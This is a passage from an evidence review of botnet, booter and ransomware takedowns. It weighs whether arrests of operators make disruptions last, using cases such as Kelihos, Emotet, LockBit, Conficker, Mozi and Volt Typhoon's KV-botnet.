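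Georgoulias and colleagues record which botnets recovered. Srizbi's owners regained control in 2008 through its domain generation algorithm, although the defenders had registered domain names in advance. Mariposa's operator regained control through bribery before his arrest. Pushdo/Cutwail was disrupted only briefly in 2010 and was still among the largest spam botnets two years later. Ramnit and TrickBot also came back. These are five of 28, but the remaining 23 can't all be counted as successes. Georgoulias and colleagues say that they concentrated on successful takedowns, and they rarely give a botnet's size a year later.

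They also argue that combining technical and legal methods works better than either alone. Their examples of the combination are Waledac, Rustock, Coreflood and Kelihos, and their examples of a purely technical approach are Torpig, Ozdok and Pushdo. Kelihos is an odd example of success, because it kept returning. The comparison is some evidence that legal methods help, but it is little evidence about arrests, because "legal" here mostly means court orders against servers and domains.

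Ife and colleagues give a more precise picture of a few cases. They used records of software downloads from 12 million users of Symantec's security products, covering one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016. Police acted against three malware operations in that year, and the researchers could see how many files each delivered and from which servers.

Police had arrested one Dridex operator before the data began, and they redirected its domains to a sinkhole for about 60 days in late 2015. Dridex kept growing until the end of February 2016. Its operators used more servers in the United States and Britain, whose police were leading the takedown, which may have been retaliation or just a way to replace lost servers. Ife and colleagues point out that the servers in the sinkhole may not have been the ones delivering the malware. From March, activity shrank about as fast as it had grown,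 and no one knows why. The arrest didn't stop Dridex, but Dridex was much smaller by the autumn of 2016 than at its peak.

In December 2015, police and security companies seized servers and put Dorkbot's domains in a sinkhole. Activity dropped sharply but briefly, and Ife and colleagues saw no remaining effect when their data ended almost ten months later. Georgoulias and colleagues, however, list the same action as a takedown that was "finally achieved". Dorkbot's operators were already moving between servers in different countries and replacing almost all their files every week, which may have made the operation hard to disrupt.

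In November 2015, Russian police arrested people behind Dyre, a program for stealing bank logins, and seized equipment. Ife and colleagues saw almost no Dyre downloads in their data, before or after the arrests, so they followed Upatre, the program that usually installed it. Upatre downloads fell rapidly in the weeks after the arrests. From April 2016, however, Upatre's operators moved to new domains, probably produced by a domain generation algorithm, and used a wider range of other malware to deliver it. These data are not enough to tell whether Dyre itself ended.

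Both operations that faced a seizure dropped sharply at first, and Dridex, which faced a sinkhole, did not. Ife and colleagues note that this fits the finding that physical seizure has larger effects. But the cases were one arrest alongside a seizure, one seizure without an arrest and one arrest followed by a sinkhole, so no two differ only in whether police arrested someone. Ife and colleagues also mention an earlier attempt to build a database of 19 takedowns from 2008 to 2014 and a model for predicting success. As far as they knew, that work was still unfinished.

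### Kelihos, GameOver Zeus and TrickBot

Repeated takedowns of Kelihos allow a comparison within one botnet. Defenders cut its communications in September 2011, but its operators released new variants soon afterwards. Another takedown followed in April 2012, and in 2013 the security company CrowdStrike used false peers to redirect a third version, Kelihos.C. By 2017 the botnet was sending millions of spam emails a day. That April, the FBI, CrowdStrike and the Shadowserver Foundation redirected the machines and backup domains of the latest version, Kelihos.E, and seized servers. Police arrested its operator the same year.

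This sequence is consistent with the arrest having ended Kelihos, but doesn't prove it. Three technical takedowns failed, and Georgoulias and colleagues list no Kelihos takedown after 2017. But their survey ends in 2021, and it also lists none in the four years between 2013 and 2017, when the botnet was alive. Even if Kelihos did end in 2017, the arrest may not have been the reason, because the last operation combined several methods. A yearly count of Kelihos infections from 2016 to 2019 would show whether the botnet died. Judging the arrest's role would require some sign of whether anyone other than the operator had the code and tried to restart it.

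GameOver Zeus is a similar case without an arrest. It was a peer-to-peer botnet of more than a million machines that stole bank logins and caused over $100 million in losses. In Operation Tovar in 2014, the FBI and its partners also used false peers. Internet providers disabled the machines that relayed orders from the criminals' server, and the partners had already registered the backup domain names. American prosecutors charged the operator, but police never caught him. Georgoulias and colleagues record no return of the botnet. If a count of infections confirmed that GameOver Zeus stayed small for a year, it would be the clearest known example of technical disruption working while the operator remained free.

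TrickBot shows that disabling nearly all of a botnet's servers may not be enough to stop it for long. In October 2020, Microsoft got 19 of TrickBot's addresses in the United States shut down and sent infected machines a configuration file that would disconnect them from their controllers. The operators kept changing servers, added some hidden inside the anonymity network Tor, and got help from Emotet in infecting new machines. Microsoft and its partners then disabled 120 of the 128 servers they knew about. By February 2021, TrickBot was at the top of a malware ranking, replacing Emotet, which police had just taken down. That November, TrickBot was still large enough to help relaunch Emotet.

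### Operation Endgame and the VenomRAT contrast

Operation Endgame, which began in May 2024, is the best source of recent comparisons because police attack several kinds of malware at once and arrest people in only some cases. According to Spamhaus, the first round targeted IcedID, Smokeloader, SystemBC, Pikabot and Bumblebee.

Twice a year, Spamhaus lists the 20 kinds of malware for which it sees the most command-and-control servers. Its *Botnet Threat Update July to December 2025* (2026) also gives figures for the first half of 2025, which includes the twelve-month mark for the first round. None of the five targets was in the top 20 in that half. One program on the list had only 103 servers, so each target had at most that many. This is mildly encouraging, but without server counts from before May 2024, it doesn't show that the targets had shrunk. Spamhaus also groups many kinds of malware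 that share infrastructure under the label FluBot, so it may have counted some of the targets' servers there.

The FBI announced its operation against the Qakbot botnet on 29 August 2023, after Spamhaus had seen the number of infected addresses grow for years. Qakbot too was missing from the top 20 in the second half of 2025, when the last program on the list had 135 servers. That period includes the 24-month mark, but there is no earlier count for comparison, and the arrests and the botnet's state at twelve months remain to be established.

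*Botnet Spotlight*, a Spamhaus blog post from January 2026 (Arnold, 2026), contrasts two later targets. Police acted against Latrodectus, a program for installing other malware, in May 2025, but it reappeared in the second half of the year with 370 servers, ranking 14th. In November, police arrested the alleged developer of VenomRAT, and Arnold thought this would probably cause a lasting decline. He cited an old saying among people who fight online abuse that takedowns without arrests only produce smarter criminals.

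The next set of figures, in *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026), doesn't support the contrast. VenomRAT's server count fell 39%, from 185 to 113, but the total for all malware fell 30%, so VenomRAT's share only went from 0.86% to 0.76%. XWorm and QuasarRAT, two similar programs that police had not targeted in the November round, fell 66% and 51%. Latrodectus dropped out of the top 20. The 20th program had 65 servers, so Latrodectus had lost at least 82% of its servers without an arrest.

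Adding Rhadamanthys to the comparison weakens the case for the saying. Police took down this password stealer in the same November round as VenomRAT, and Spamhaus reported no related arrests. Rhadamanthys had 604 servers in the second half of 2025 and no more than 65 in the next six months. That fall of at least 89% is more than twice the fall for VenomRAT, whose alleged developer was in custody.

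The role of the person arrested may explain this. A developer's arrest does not stop customers from using the copies they already have, so it may take longer to show in the count. The counts are also a rough measure, since one server can control ten victims or ten thousand. Still, according to the saying, targets without arrests will return stronger, but in the first half of 2026 the two that Spamhaus was watching were nearly gone from its list.

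### Fifteen takedowns compared

The table applies the twelve-month test to 15 takedowns from these studies and the three case histories. "None recorded" means that the works named here describe the operation but mention no arrest. "No return recorded" is weaker than evidence that the botnet stayed small, so those cases count as not established.

| Takedown | Main methods | Arrest | State at about twelve months | Verdict |
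|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushdo/Cutwail, 2010 | Server shutdown | None recorded | Recovered; among the largest spam botnets in 2012 | Not lasting |
| Bredolab, 2010 | Server shutdown and seizure | Yes | No return recorded | Not established |
| Rustock, 2011 | Server seizure | None recorded | No return recorded | Not established |
| Kelihos, 2011 | Disruption of communications | None recorded | New variants; another takedown within seven months | Not lasting |
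| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | False peers, blocked domains | None; operator charged | No return recorded | Not established |
| Ramnit, 2015 | Server shutdown, domain seizure | None | Returned within months | Not lasting |
| Dridex, 2015 | Sinkhole | One operator | Grew for five months, then shrank | Disputed |
| Dorkbot, 2015 | Sinkhole, seizure | None recorded | No visible effect after almost ten months | Not lasting |
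| Avalanche, 2016 | Server seizure, blocked domains | Five; alleged leader escaped | Did not return | Lasting |
| Kelihos, 2017 | False peers, sinkhole, server seizure | Operator | No return recorded | Not established |
| TrickBot, 2020 | Server shutdown | None recorded | Recovered; helped relaunch Emotet | Not lasting |
| Emotet, 2021 | Takeover, mass uninstall | Two administrators | Returned; measures of its size conflict | Disputed |
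| Qakbot, 2023 | FBI operation | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| LockBit, 2024 | Server seizure, exposure, sanctions | Two at first, more later | Weaker than before | Lasting |
| Latrodectus, 2025 | Operation Endgame | None recorded | Returned, then shrank to 65 servers or fewer | Lasting |

Among takedowns with an arrest, those of Avalanche and LockBit had lasting success and none clearly failed, though the outcomes for Emotet and Dridex are disputed. Among those without an arrest, only the Latrodectus takedown lasted, and five failed. Counting Latrodectus as a success is generous, since it would have been a failure under a six-month cut-off and its operators may have moved to other malware.

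If Emotet and Dridex both count as failures, two of the four takedowns with arrests lasted, against one of the six without. This difference could easily be chance. If arrests made no difference and the three lasting successes fell at random among the ten takedowns, at least two would fall in the group with arrests in 40 of the 120 possible combinations, or one time in three.

If Emotet and Dridex both count as lasting successes, all four takedowns with arrests succeeded, compared with one of the six without. The probability of that by chance is 6 in 252, or about 2.4%. The evidence for arrests is therefore negligible or fairly strong depending on how these two cases are classified. Emotet's operators had regained their reach but only about 8% of their infected machines. Dridex was probably a failure by this measure, because it grew after the arrest and nothing links its later decline to the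 police. If Dridex counts as a failure and Emotet as a success, the probability is about 12%.

If every case with no recorded return counts as a lasting success, four of the six takedowns with arrests succeeded, as did three of the eight without. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that favourable to arrests about 30% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that arrests went with lasting success.

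None of the four arrests with a known or disputed outcome clearly removed the person in charge. The alleged leaders of Avalanche, Emotet and LockBit all stayed free for at least a year, and Dridex lost one of several operators. Cases such as Kelihos in 2017, where police did arrest the operator, would better test whether arresting the people behind the malware makes a takedown last, but nobody has published figures for those cases a year later.

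### Why the count can mislead

Police can arrest operators only in places where the authorities will act, and those places may differ in other ways. Georgoulias and colleagues place the people behind Necurs in Russia. Team Cymru's *Inside DanaBot's Infrastructure* traces the management of DanaBot, an Endgame target, to addresses in residential areas of Novosibirsk. An operator out of reach of Western police can rebuild with little risk. His botnet may return because he is free, which is the argument for arrests, or because he has easier access to hosting companies that ignore complaints, or because he is more experienced. A table like the one above can't separate these explanations.

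An operator's carelessness can also make arrests look more effective than they are. Spanish police caught Mariposa's operator because he once forgot to hide his location. Someone who makes that mistake may also choose weak passwords and keep no backups, which would make his botnet easier to keep down whether or not he was in prison.

Arrests also tend to come with larger police operations. Police prepared the Avalanche takedown for years, while the action against Pushdo/Cutwail consisted mainly of internet providers switching off servers. In December 2022 police arrested seven people while the FBI seized the domains of the 48 largest booters, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025). If larger operations have longer-lasting effects, arrests will look effective even if the seizures caused those effects. However, police also choose the biggest targets for their biggest operations, and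 a large criminal business with plenty of money and staff should be better at recovering, which would make arrests look less effective.

The timing of arrests also distorts the count. When a botnet returns, police have more time to find its operators, so an arrest can follow a failed takedown, as happened with Mariposa. A successful takedown can also lead to arrests, because the seized servers hold evidence. A fair count would include only arrests made before the outcome was known. Both disputed cases meet that condition, and so do the first LockBit arrests, but police arrested LockBit's alleged developer six months after the takedown.

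Failed takedowns can go unrecorded because companies and police announce takedowns on the day but rarely publish a count a year later. Georgoulias and colleagues chose notable and successful operations, and Ife and colleagues warn that botnets chosen for takedown may differ from those that police leave alone. A small action that changed nothing will probably never appear in a survey. Some successes are missing too, because people write about a botnet's return but rarely about one that is still dead. Without a complete list of takedowns, nobody knows whether more failures or more successes are missing.

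Repeated takedowns distort the count further, because a botnet that keeps returning can appear in a list several times. Kelihos was taken down at least three times before its operator's arrest. Listing each takedown separately would make the group without arrests look worse, even though all of them targeted the same operation, so the table above includes only the 2011 Kelihos takedown attempt.

A better test would begin before the outcomes are known. Police could register each takedown on the day it happens, with the roles of anyone arrested, and an organisation such as Spamhaus or the Shadowserver Foundation could publish the size of the malware operation every month for two years. Operation Endgame already comes close to this, since its November 2025 round hit VenomRAT and Rhadamanthys at the same time. Another pair dates from May 2026. SecurityWeek reported that month that a 23-year-old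 man had been arrested in Canada for allegedly operating the Kimwolf botnet, and that security companies, which have no power to arrest anyone, had disabled all four channels through which the GlassWorm malware received commands. The twelve-month results for both are due in May 2027.

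## Does arresting operators shrink the trade or make room for rivals?

A takedown can pass the twelve-month test without shrinking the trade, because the operation's customers may buy the same service from a rival. People who favour arrests argue that they affect the whole trade by taking scarce skills off the market (incapacitation) and frightening people whom police haven't caught (deterrence). The main objection is that arresting one operator mostly helps his competitors if customers can easily switch suppliers (displacement).

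Some simple arithmetic shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose police arrest an operator who supplies a share s of all attacks. A fraction d of his business moves to rivals, and fear puts an end to a fraction q of everyone else's. Total attacks then fall by

s(1 − d) + (1 − s)q

If an arrested operator had 20% of the market, 90% of his business moves to rivals and the arrest scares off nobody else, the trade shrinks by only 2%. If the arrest also scares off a tenth of the remaining 80%, the trade shrinks by 10%. Where customers switch easily, almost all the benefit has to come from scaring others out of the trade.

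### Forty-five arrests in the booter trade

The best measurements are of booters, because researchers can count many of their attacks directly. *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) uses data from honeypots, which are servers that imitate the badly configured machines that booters bounce their traffic through. When a booter tries to use a honeypot, it records the attack and the victim's country.

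The researchers fitted a regression to weekly attack totals from June 2016 to January 2019, accounting for the time of year and the upward trend. Where attacks dropped below the prediction, they tested whether the drop was statistically significant and compared its timing with police actions. They also interviewed nine booter providers, FBI agents and an official of Britain's National Crime Agency, and searched about 1.8 million chat messages.

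| Date | Action | Arrests | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Arrests at the booter vDOS | 2 | Not significant | – |
| October 2016 | Arrests at the booter Lizardstresser | 2 | Not significant | – |
| October 2016 | Hack Forums closes its booter section | 0 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2016 | Operation Tarpit | 34 | Not significant | – |
| April 2018 | Arrests at the booter Webstresser, site shut down | 4 | −21% | 3 weeks |
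| December 2018 | FBI seizes 15 domains | 3 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Three campaigns, which accounted for 38 of the 45 arrests, had no significant effect. The longest-lasting drop came without any arrest. Hack Forums, a popular meeting place for low-level hackers, let booters advertise to a large audience until American authorities warned its administrator that he might face legal consequences. The booters scattered to small chat channels and never rebuilt a shared marketplace.

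The Webstresser arrests shut down what people in the trade generally considered the most widely used booter, whose attacks many smaller sites had been reselling. Even so, the effect lasted only about three weeks, as customers found other suppliers. In the Netherlands, whose police had made the arrests, attacks more than doubled for four weeks, probably in protest.

The finding of no effect is weaker evidence against arresting operators than the total of 45 arrests suggests, because only four were of suspected operators. Another 34 came from Operation Tarpit, which targeted young people who had paid for attacks. The data also begin only three months before the first two operator arrests. The researchers tested only visible drops, so they could have missed a small or gradual effect.

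Arrests may also have contributed to the success of the December 2018 takedown. Collier and colleagues credit the seizures and the pressure on server managers, who do the dull and risky work of keeping a booter running. About 50 booters were active at any time, but only the top ten carried out many attacks, and smaller ones resold capacity from them. After the seizures several server managers quit, and one told the researchers that the work was no longer worth the risk. The FBI had announced criminal charges alongside the seizures, so the risk he meant probably included arrest.

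The action also displaced business, as critics of arrests predict. One of the few large booters that the FBI had not acted against took over much of the trade and soon accounted for more than 60% of the attacks that booters reported on their own websites. It was hosted outside the United States.

The effect of court sentences is harder to interpret. The largest drop in the study, 40% over eight weeks, began around the October 2018 sentencing of one of the people behind the Mirai botnet. The researchers attribute it to other causes, such as large booters closing temporarily for unrelated reasons. They found no discussion of sentencing in the chat channels, and booter providers said they assumed convicted operators had made avoidable mistakes. This reading is reasonable, but the researchers rely mostly on interviews to treat this drop as a coincidence and another as an effect of police action.

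The cheapest intervention was an advertising campaign that cost a few thousand pounds. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts to tell British users aged 16 to 24 who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Growth in attacks on British victims almost stopped, while attacks in the United States kept rising. But *Assessing the Aftermath* notes that the effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

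### The seizures of December 2022

The December 2022 action against the 48 largest booters was a much bigger test. *Assessing the Aftermath* compares four sets of attack records: two from honeypot networks, one from alerts by customers of the security company Netscout, and one from the totals that booters publish about themselves. The researchers also worked with the police and hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites, so they could see who tried to visit those sites.

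Of the 48 booters, 25 returned under new domain names, half of them within 19 hours. The revived sites got 80–90% fewer visits than before. The other 23 never came back. Police had arrested only seven people, so most of those 23 probably closed even though their operators were free. Two operators openly gave up, offering their code for sale or looking for legitimate programming work.

The researchers estimate that attacks fell by 20–40% after the seizures, for at most about six weeks. Their regression coefficients, converted to percentages, show falls of 39% and 43% in the two honeypot networks, 16% in Netscout's records of the type of attack that booters mostly use, and 13% in the booters' own totals. Around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, attacks had also fallen by 37% in one of the honeypot networks and by 18% in Netscout's records, slightly more than Netscout recorded after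 the seizures.

The seizures probably had some effect, because all four sources show a significant drop in 2022 and only two show one in 2021. But the researchers treat the total as an upper bound. It is also hard to tell how much of the December 2018 drop was due to the FBI, since that study covered only three Christmases.

In May 2023, police seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already seized in December. All 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours, and none of the four sources shows a significant change in attacks. The first wave had driven out the less committed operators, and those who remained were better prepared. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves. Most of the recovery this time came from small new sites, and the two largest didn't absorb their rivals' business.

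Police can also exploit displacement. When they seized the drug market AlphaBay in 2017, many users moved to Hansa, another market, which Dutch police were secretly running. The National Crime Agency tried something similar in 2022, setting up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered. The sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, and interest faded after about a week. The agency mainly wanted to make customers wonder whether the next booter was genuine. Hack Forums users did begin to warn each other about police traps, and talk of booters being legal or ignored by police became much rarer than it had been five years earlier.

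Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the same researchers, concludes that police probably can't eliminate the trade but can push it back in repeated waves. The second wave had no measurable effect on attacks, which counts against this. Repeated waves are easier to justify if the aim is to make the business tiresome and unprofitable, or to protect victims during school holidays.

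### Ransomware after the large operations

Ransomware groups are much richer than booters, and police have put far more effort into them. Even so, the number of victims posted on leak sites more than doubled in the year after Operation Cronos, the police action against LockBit. Check Point Research counted 977 victims in the first quarter of 2024, when the operation took place, and 2,285 a year later. About 390 of those 2,285 came from a single Cl0p campaign, but the total without Cl0p was still almost 1,900.

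The count then dipped to about 1,600 victims in the third quarter of 2025, or 520 to 540 a month, according to Check Point figures summarised in Electronics Media's *India Among Top 10 Ransomware-Hit Nations in Q3 2025*. The dip followed RansomHub's collapse that April, which no police action is known to have caused. By the third quarter of 2026 the total had reached a record 2,830. The research firm Comparitech's count for that quarter was similar at 2,627, also a record, as Coker (2026) reports in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*.

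Nord Security, another security company, thinks police action reduced ransomware for a time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026), it attributes lower activity in 2025 to the action against groups such as LockBit, BlackCat and RansomHub, and the 50% rise since then to the market stabilising. But by other counts, 2025 was the busiest year on record up to then, which is difficult to reconcile with Nord's explanation. Nord could still be right if it means there would have been even more attacks without the police action, but a count of victims can't show that.

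Ransomware payments appear to have changed little in 2025, although the number of victims rose 50%. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimates that victims paid $820 million, 8% less than in 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The total may eventually exceed $900 million as investigators identify more payments, which would turn the fall into a slight rise. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the share of victims who paid fell from 63% to 29% in a year. If that share and the 50% rise in victims refer to the same population, about 30% fewer victims paid in 2025, and the average payment rose by about a third.

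Ransomware income has been flat or shrinking while the number of victims has grown. Police may have helped hold income down, since Operation Cronos showed victims that LockBit kept data it had promised to delete. Better backups and public refusals to pay could explain as much, and none of this is evidence that arrests in particular had an effect.

The clearest evidence of displacement is the movement of affiliates between groups. RansomHub filled the gap that LockBit left in 2024, and Qilin grew when RansomHub disappeared, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025*. An affiliate known as Hastalamuerte had reportedly worked with LockBit and two other groups before he joined Qilin. He left after a dispute over an unpaid commission of about $48,000 and founded The Gentlemen, which lured former colleagues with 90% of each ransom instead of the usual 70–80%. The group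 went from no victims in August 2025 to 166 in the first quarter of 2026. By Nord's count, it overtook Qilin in the third quarter.

Police action can benefit smaller rivals. Check Point counted 51 active groups in the first quarter of 2024. Help Net Security reported 117 in the third quarter of 2026, when groups outside the top ten accounted for most victims for the first time.

Publicly naming an operator can shut down a small group without changing the total number of victims across all groups. In January 2026 Interpol put the alleged operator of the group Devman on its wanted list. Devman's leak sites were offline by early February, and its victims fell from 82 in one quarter to 25 in the next, 24 of them posted in January. But the monthly total for all groups changed little, with 732 victims in January, 684 in February and 706 in March.

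### Mirai, Aisuru and Kimwolf

Mirai shows how little an arrest can achieve once the code is public. The program infected cameras, routers and other household devices by trying a list of factory-set passwords, and linked them into a botnet. In the autumn of 2016, one of the three young Americans behind it published the source code on Hack Forums. All three pleaded guilty in 2017 and were sentenced in 2018. By then anyone could download the code, change it and start a botnet, and people have been doing so ever since.

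Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai, appeared in late 2024. By mid-2025 it was launching record-breaking attacks, and that October its operators used it to start a variant called Kimwolf. Home routers normally shield the devices behind them from the internet, but Kimwolf could reach those devices in a new way. In January 2026, the security company Synthient published the weakness Kimwolf relied on. This slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several other botnets have since copied the method and now compete for the same devices, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

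Authorities disrupted the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets in March 2026. American authorities seized domains and servers, and police in Canada and Germany took action against the alleged operators. Krebs on Security had already named a 22-year-old Canadian as a core operator of Kimwolf, and its sources described the other main suspect as a 15-year-old in Germany.

The arrest of an alleged operator in Canada two months later may well end Kimwolf, but it can't stop imitators from using the same method. JackSkid, for example, was already looking for devices inside home networks, much as Kimwolf did. To find out whether the March action shrank the trade, researchers would have to count the infected devices in all botnets that use the method, before and after. A count of Kimwolf alone would mostly show whether others had taken over its devices. Fixing the devices would hurt every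 such botnet at once.

### When an arrest reduces the whole trade

Arrests are most likely to shrink a trade when few people have the skills to run it. The booter trade came close to this in 2018, when a few server managers supplied most of the attacks and many small sites depended on them. Ransomware seems to be moving in the opposite direction. In the third quarter of 2026, 42 groups posted their first known victims. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) says leaked chats from The Gentlemen revealed "how little it now takes to build a top three ransomware business".

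The group n0n, which relies on commercial AI services, ranked third in October 2026, within a month of first appearing, according to @IT's *ランサムウェア被害は減るどころか過去最多 不正アクセスが相次ぐ影で1063件を記録* (2026). Spanish and German police broke up another group, KillSec, in 2026, and its suspected operator is 16 years old. If teenagers and newcomers can run these businesses, police can't arrest people faster than others replace them.

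For an arrest to reduce the supply of malware, the code also has to be private, unlike Mirai's or LockBit's. Police therefore gain most by arresting a developer early, before he sells kits or publishes the code to hide among his imitators. A later arrest may still be just and yield useful evidence, but it won't reduce the supply.

Finally, the people who remain must believe that they could be next, and in 2018 they mostly didn't. "The FBI has no control over France", one booter user wrote, and providers outside the United States and Europe felt fairly safe. They were probably right about their odds, since arresting someone abroad for a minor attack is expensive. Publicity can make the threat more convincing than the number of arrests justifies, as the fake booters and the exposure of LockBit's affiliates both did.

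But if only some countries can make a credible threat, criminals may respond by choosing victims elsewhere. LockBit may be an example, since its victims are now less often American. Check Point Research found that the group accounted for 37% of all posted victims in Mexico and 31% of those in Brazil in the first quarter of 2026.

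## What happens to malware whose operator is gone or out of reach?

Most of the operators described so far were criminals who worked for money and whom police could have arrested if they had travelled to a cooperating country. Two other kinds of malware help show what an operator contributes. Some botnets keep running after losing their operators. Others belong to governments, and their hackers are beyond the reach of foreign courts and don't need the botnet to make money. If the two kinds respond differently to the same defences, the most likely reason is that only one has an operator.

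### Conficker after its owners lost control

The Conficker worm began to spread in November 2008 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. By January 2009 a third of all machines still lacked the patch. On 29 December its operators had released a second version that also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. The worm turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus products, which made it hard to remove.

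In late January, Microsoft, domain registries, antivirus companies and academic researchers formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block every domain name that the worm would generate. The group mostly cut off the owners, but it made small errors twice in March. The owners used these errors to move some machines to the third version, which generated far more names and also let infected machines pass updates directly to each other.

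On 9 April 2009 Conficker's owners made money from the machines the worm had infected by installing scareware, a program that frightens people into buying fake antivirus software. Close to a million people paid between $50 and $100 for it, and police stepped up their search for the worm's creators. In 2011 the FBI and police in several other countries arrested people linked to the scareware ring, which had taken about $72 million. It isn't clear that any of them had written or controlled the worm. More than seven years after Conficker appeared, the security writer Cluley wrote in *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* that its creators were still at large as far as he knew, and that Microsoft had apparently never paid its $250,000 reward for finding them.

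Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, studied what happened to the infected machines in 62 countries, using the Conficker sinkhole's logs from February 2009 to September 2014. For each country, they divided the average number of internet addresses seen per hour by the number of broadband subscribers. They counted by the hour because providers in some countries, such as Germany, typically changed a customer's address every day, so the same machine was more likely to appear twice over a longer period.

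Conficker kept growing for well over a year after the working group had cut off its owners. Most countries reached their peak around the end of 2010, probably because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines to infect. After the peak, the number of infected machines followed the curve

bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

where H is the height of the peak, t_P is the week of the peak and γ is the rate of decline per week. The median γ was 0.009, so the number of machines fell by 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or about 37%, a year. At that rate a botnet takes about a year and a half to halve, and a million machines would still be almost 100,000 five years later. The slowest countries cleaned up about 23% a year and the fastest more than 50%.

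The 2011 arrests can't have started this decline, which began months earlier. A smooth curve fitted the data closely in almost every country, which suggests that the arrests didn't speed it up much either. This is unsurprising because the arrested people no longer controlled most of the machines.

National clean-up efforts had no visible effect on Conficker either. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national centres or programmes that warned people through their internet providers about infected machines. Asghari and colleagues found no significant difference between these countries and the rest in how fast infections declined (p = 0.54), although there were so few of these countries that the test could have missed a modest effect. Some providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers that warned their customers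 said that some customers ignored the warnings and others soon caught the worm again.

Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. About a year later, DomainTools, which sells data about domain names, put the number of infected internet addresses at over 700,000. In many countries, infected machines disappeared more slowly than people in general replaced Windows XP and Vista. Asghari said in CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* that those still infected "might remain infected forever".

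Leftover infections are therefore poor evidence that an operator is still active, but they do show which machines other criminals could enter. About 15% of the addresses in the sinkhole for GameOver Zeus, the bank-fraud botnet, also appeared in Conficker's sinkhole. The overlap was 6% when the researchers compared the lists day by day.

Conficker's owners changed the worm several times in its first five months, probably in part to get around defenders who were blocking its domain names. Asghari and colleagues list no new version after April 2009. Infected machines still compute domain names that defenders can predict, so a defence from 2009 still works. But that defence isn't free, because somebody has to keep control of the names and run the sinkhole, as the Shadowserver Foundation found with Avalanche.

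### Mozi, a botnet that spreads by itself

Mozi is a more recent botnet without an active operator. It appeared in 2019 and infects routers, cameras and video recorders. Each infected device stores a copy of the malware and passes it to others, and the devices find one another through the BitTorrent file-sharing network, so police can't stop it by seizing a central server. In late 2023 somebody sent an update that shut the malware down and replaced it. Nobody has established whether the sender was Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities.

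The update did not eliminate the Mozi botnet. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen tracked it for ten months in 2025 by asking infected devices for the addresses of others and recording attacks on roughly 2,000 addresses of their own. They found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day, not far below the 17,000 or so that other researchers had counted in 2022. Half of all infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, so Mozi keeps its size only by continually infecting devices, which it does without anyone giving orders.

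The researchers identified five variants of Mozi and five configuration files, which carry the operators' commands. No new variants or files appeared during the study. The two most common files told devices to report to a website that now appears to be offline, and nobody has given the devices a new address. The newest security flaw that Mozi exploited dated from 2022.

Mozi infections rose sharply in some places. In September 2025 the number of attacking addresses at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from 4 to 1,014, but the researchers think the most likely reason is that old, vulnerable devices had come online. The mix of the five variants also shifted. So without an operator, the number of Mozi infections still changes with the number of vulnerable devices online, but Mozi's methods stay the same.

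Mohammed and colleagues warn that the operators could revive Mozi, because the devices still follow their original instructions. From the outside, an abandoned botnet looks much like one whose operator is waiting. Defences that work against Mozi today can be relied on only while nobody resumes control of it.

### Volt Typhoon's routers

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that breaks into American critical infrastructure, possibly to prepare for sabotage. It hid its traffic behind the KV-botnet, a network of home and small-office routers. Most were Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Disrupts Botnet*. The network had been active since at least February 2022.

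The KV malware existed only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removed it, and someone had to break in again to reinfect it. The KV-botnet therefore depended on continual work by its operators, whereas Conficker and Mozi could continue without theirs.

The Record's *US confirms takedown of China-run botnet targeting home and office routers* describes how the FBI remotely deleted the malware from the routers and cut their connection to the botnet. A judge signed the first warrant on 6 December 2023, and American officials confirmed the operation in January 2024. Nobody was in custody, and no American court could expect China to hand over the operators.

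Lumen's *KV-botnet* describes how the operators responded. Lumen's research unit had discovered the network and could see some of its traffic. The operators tried to break into 3,045 devices, working for eight hours without a break on 8 December, almost ten hours the next day and one hour on 11 December. Of these devices, 2,158 were NetGear ProSAFE firewalls, about a third of all such firewalls on the internet. About a fifth of all the devices they targeted contacted their server on more than one day that month, which Lumen interprets as reinfection.

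Lumen thinks the operators were reacting to the FBI, but some of the activity may have begun before the FBI acted. On 5 December, the day before the first warrant, a backup server first contacted an infected device and the operators attacked about 171 NetGear firewalls. They may already have been expanding or preparing for trouble. The much larger effort from 8 December looks more like a response to the FBI.

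The repair failed. Lumen stopped carrying traffic to the operators' servers in December and to the backup servers in January. It saw no new control servers for the KV routers that month and concluded that this part of the botnet was no longer working. A sister network called JDY, which scanned the internet for possible targets, was inactive for about 15 days, apparently because the operators were busy with the repair. JDY shrank from about 1,500 devices to about 650.

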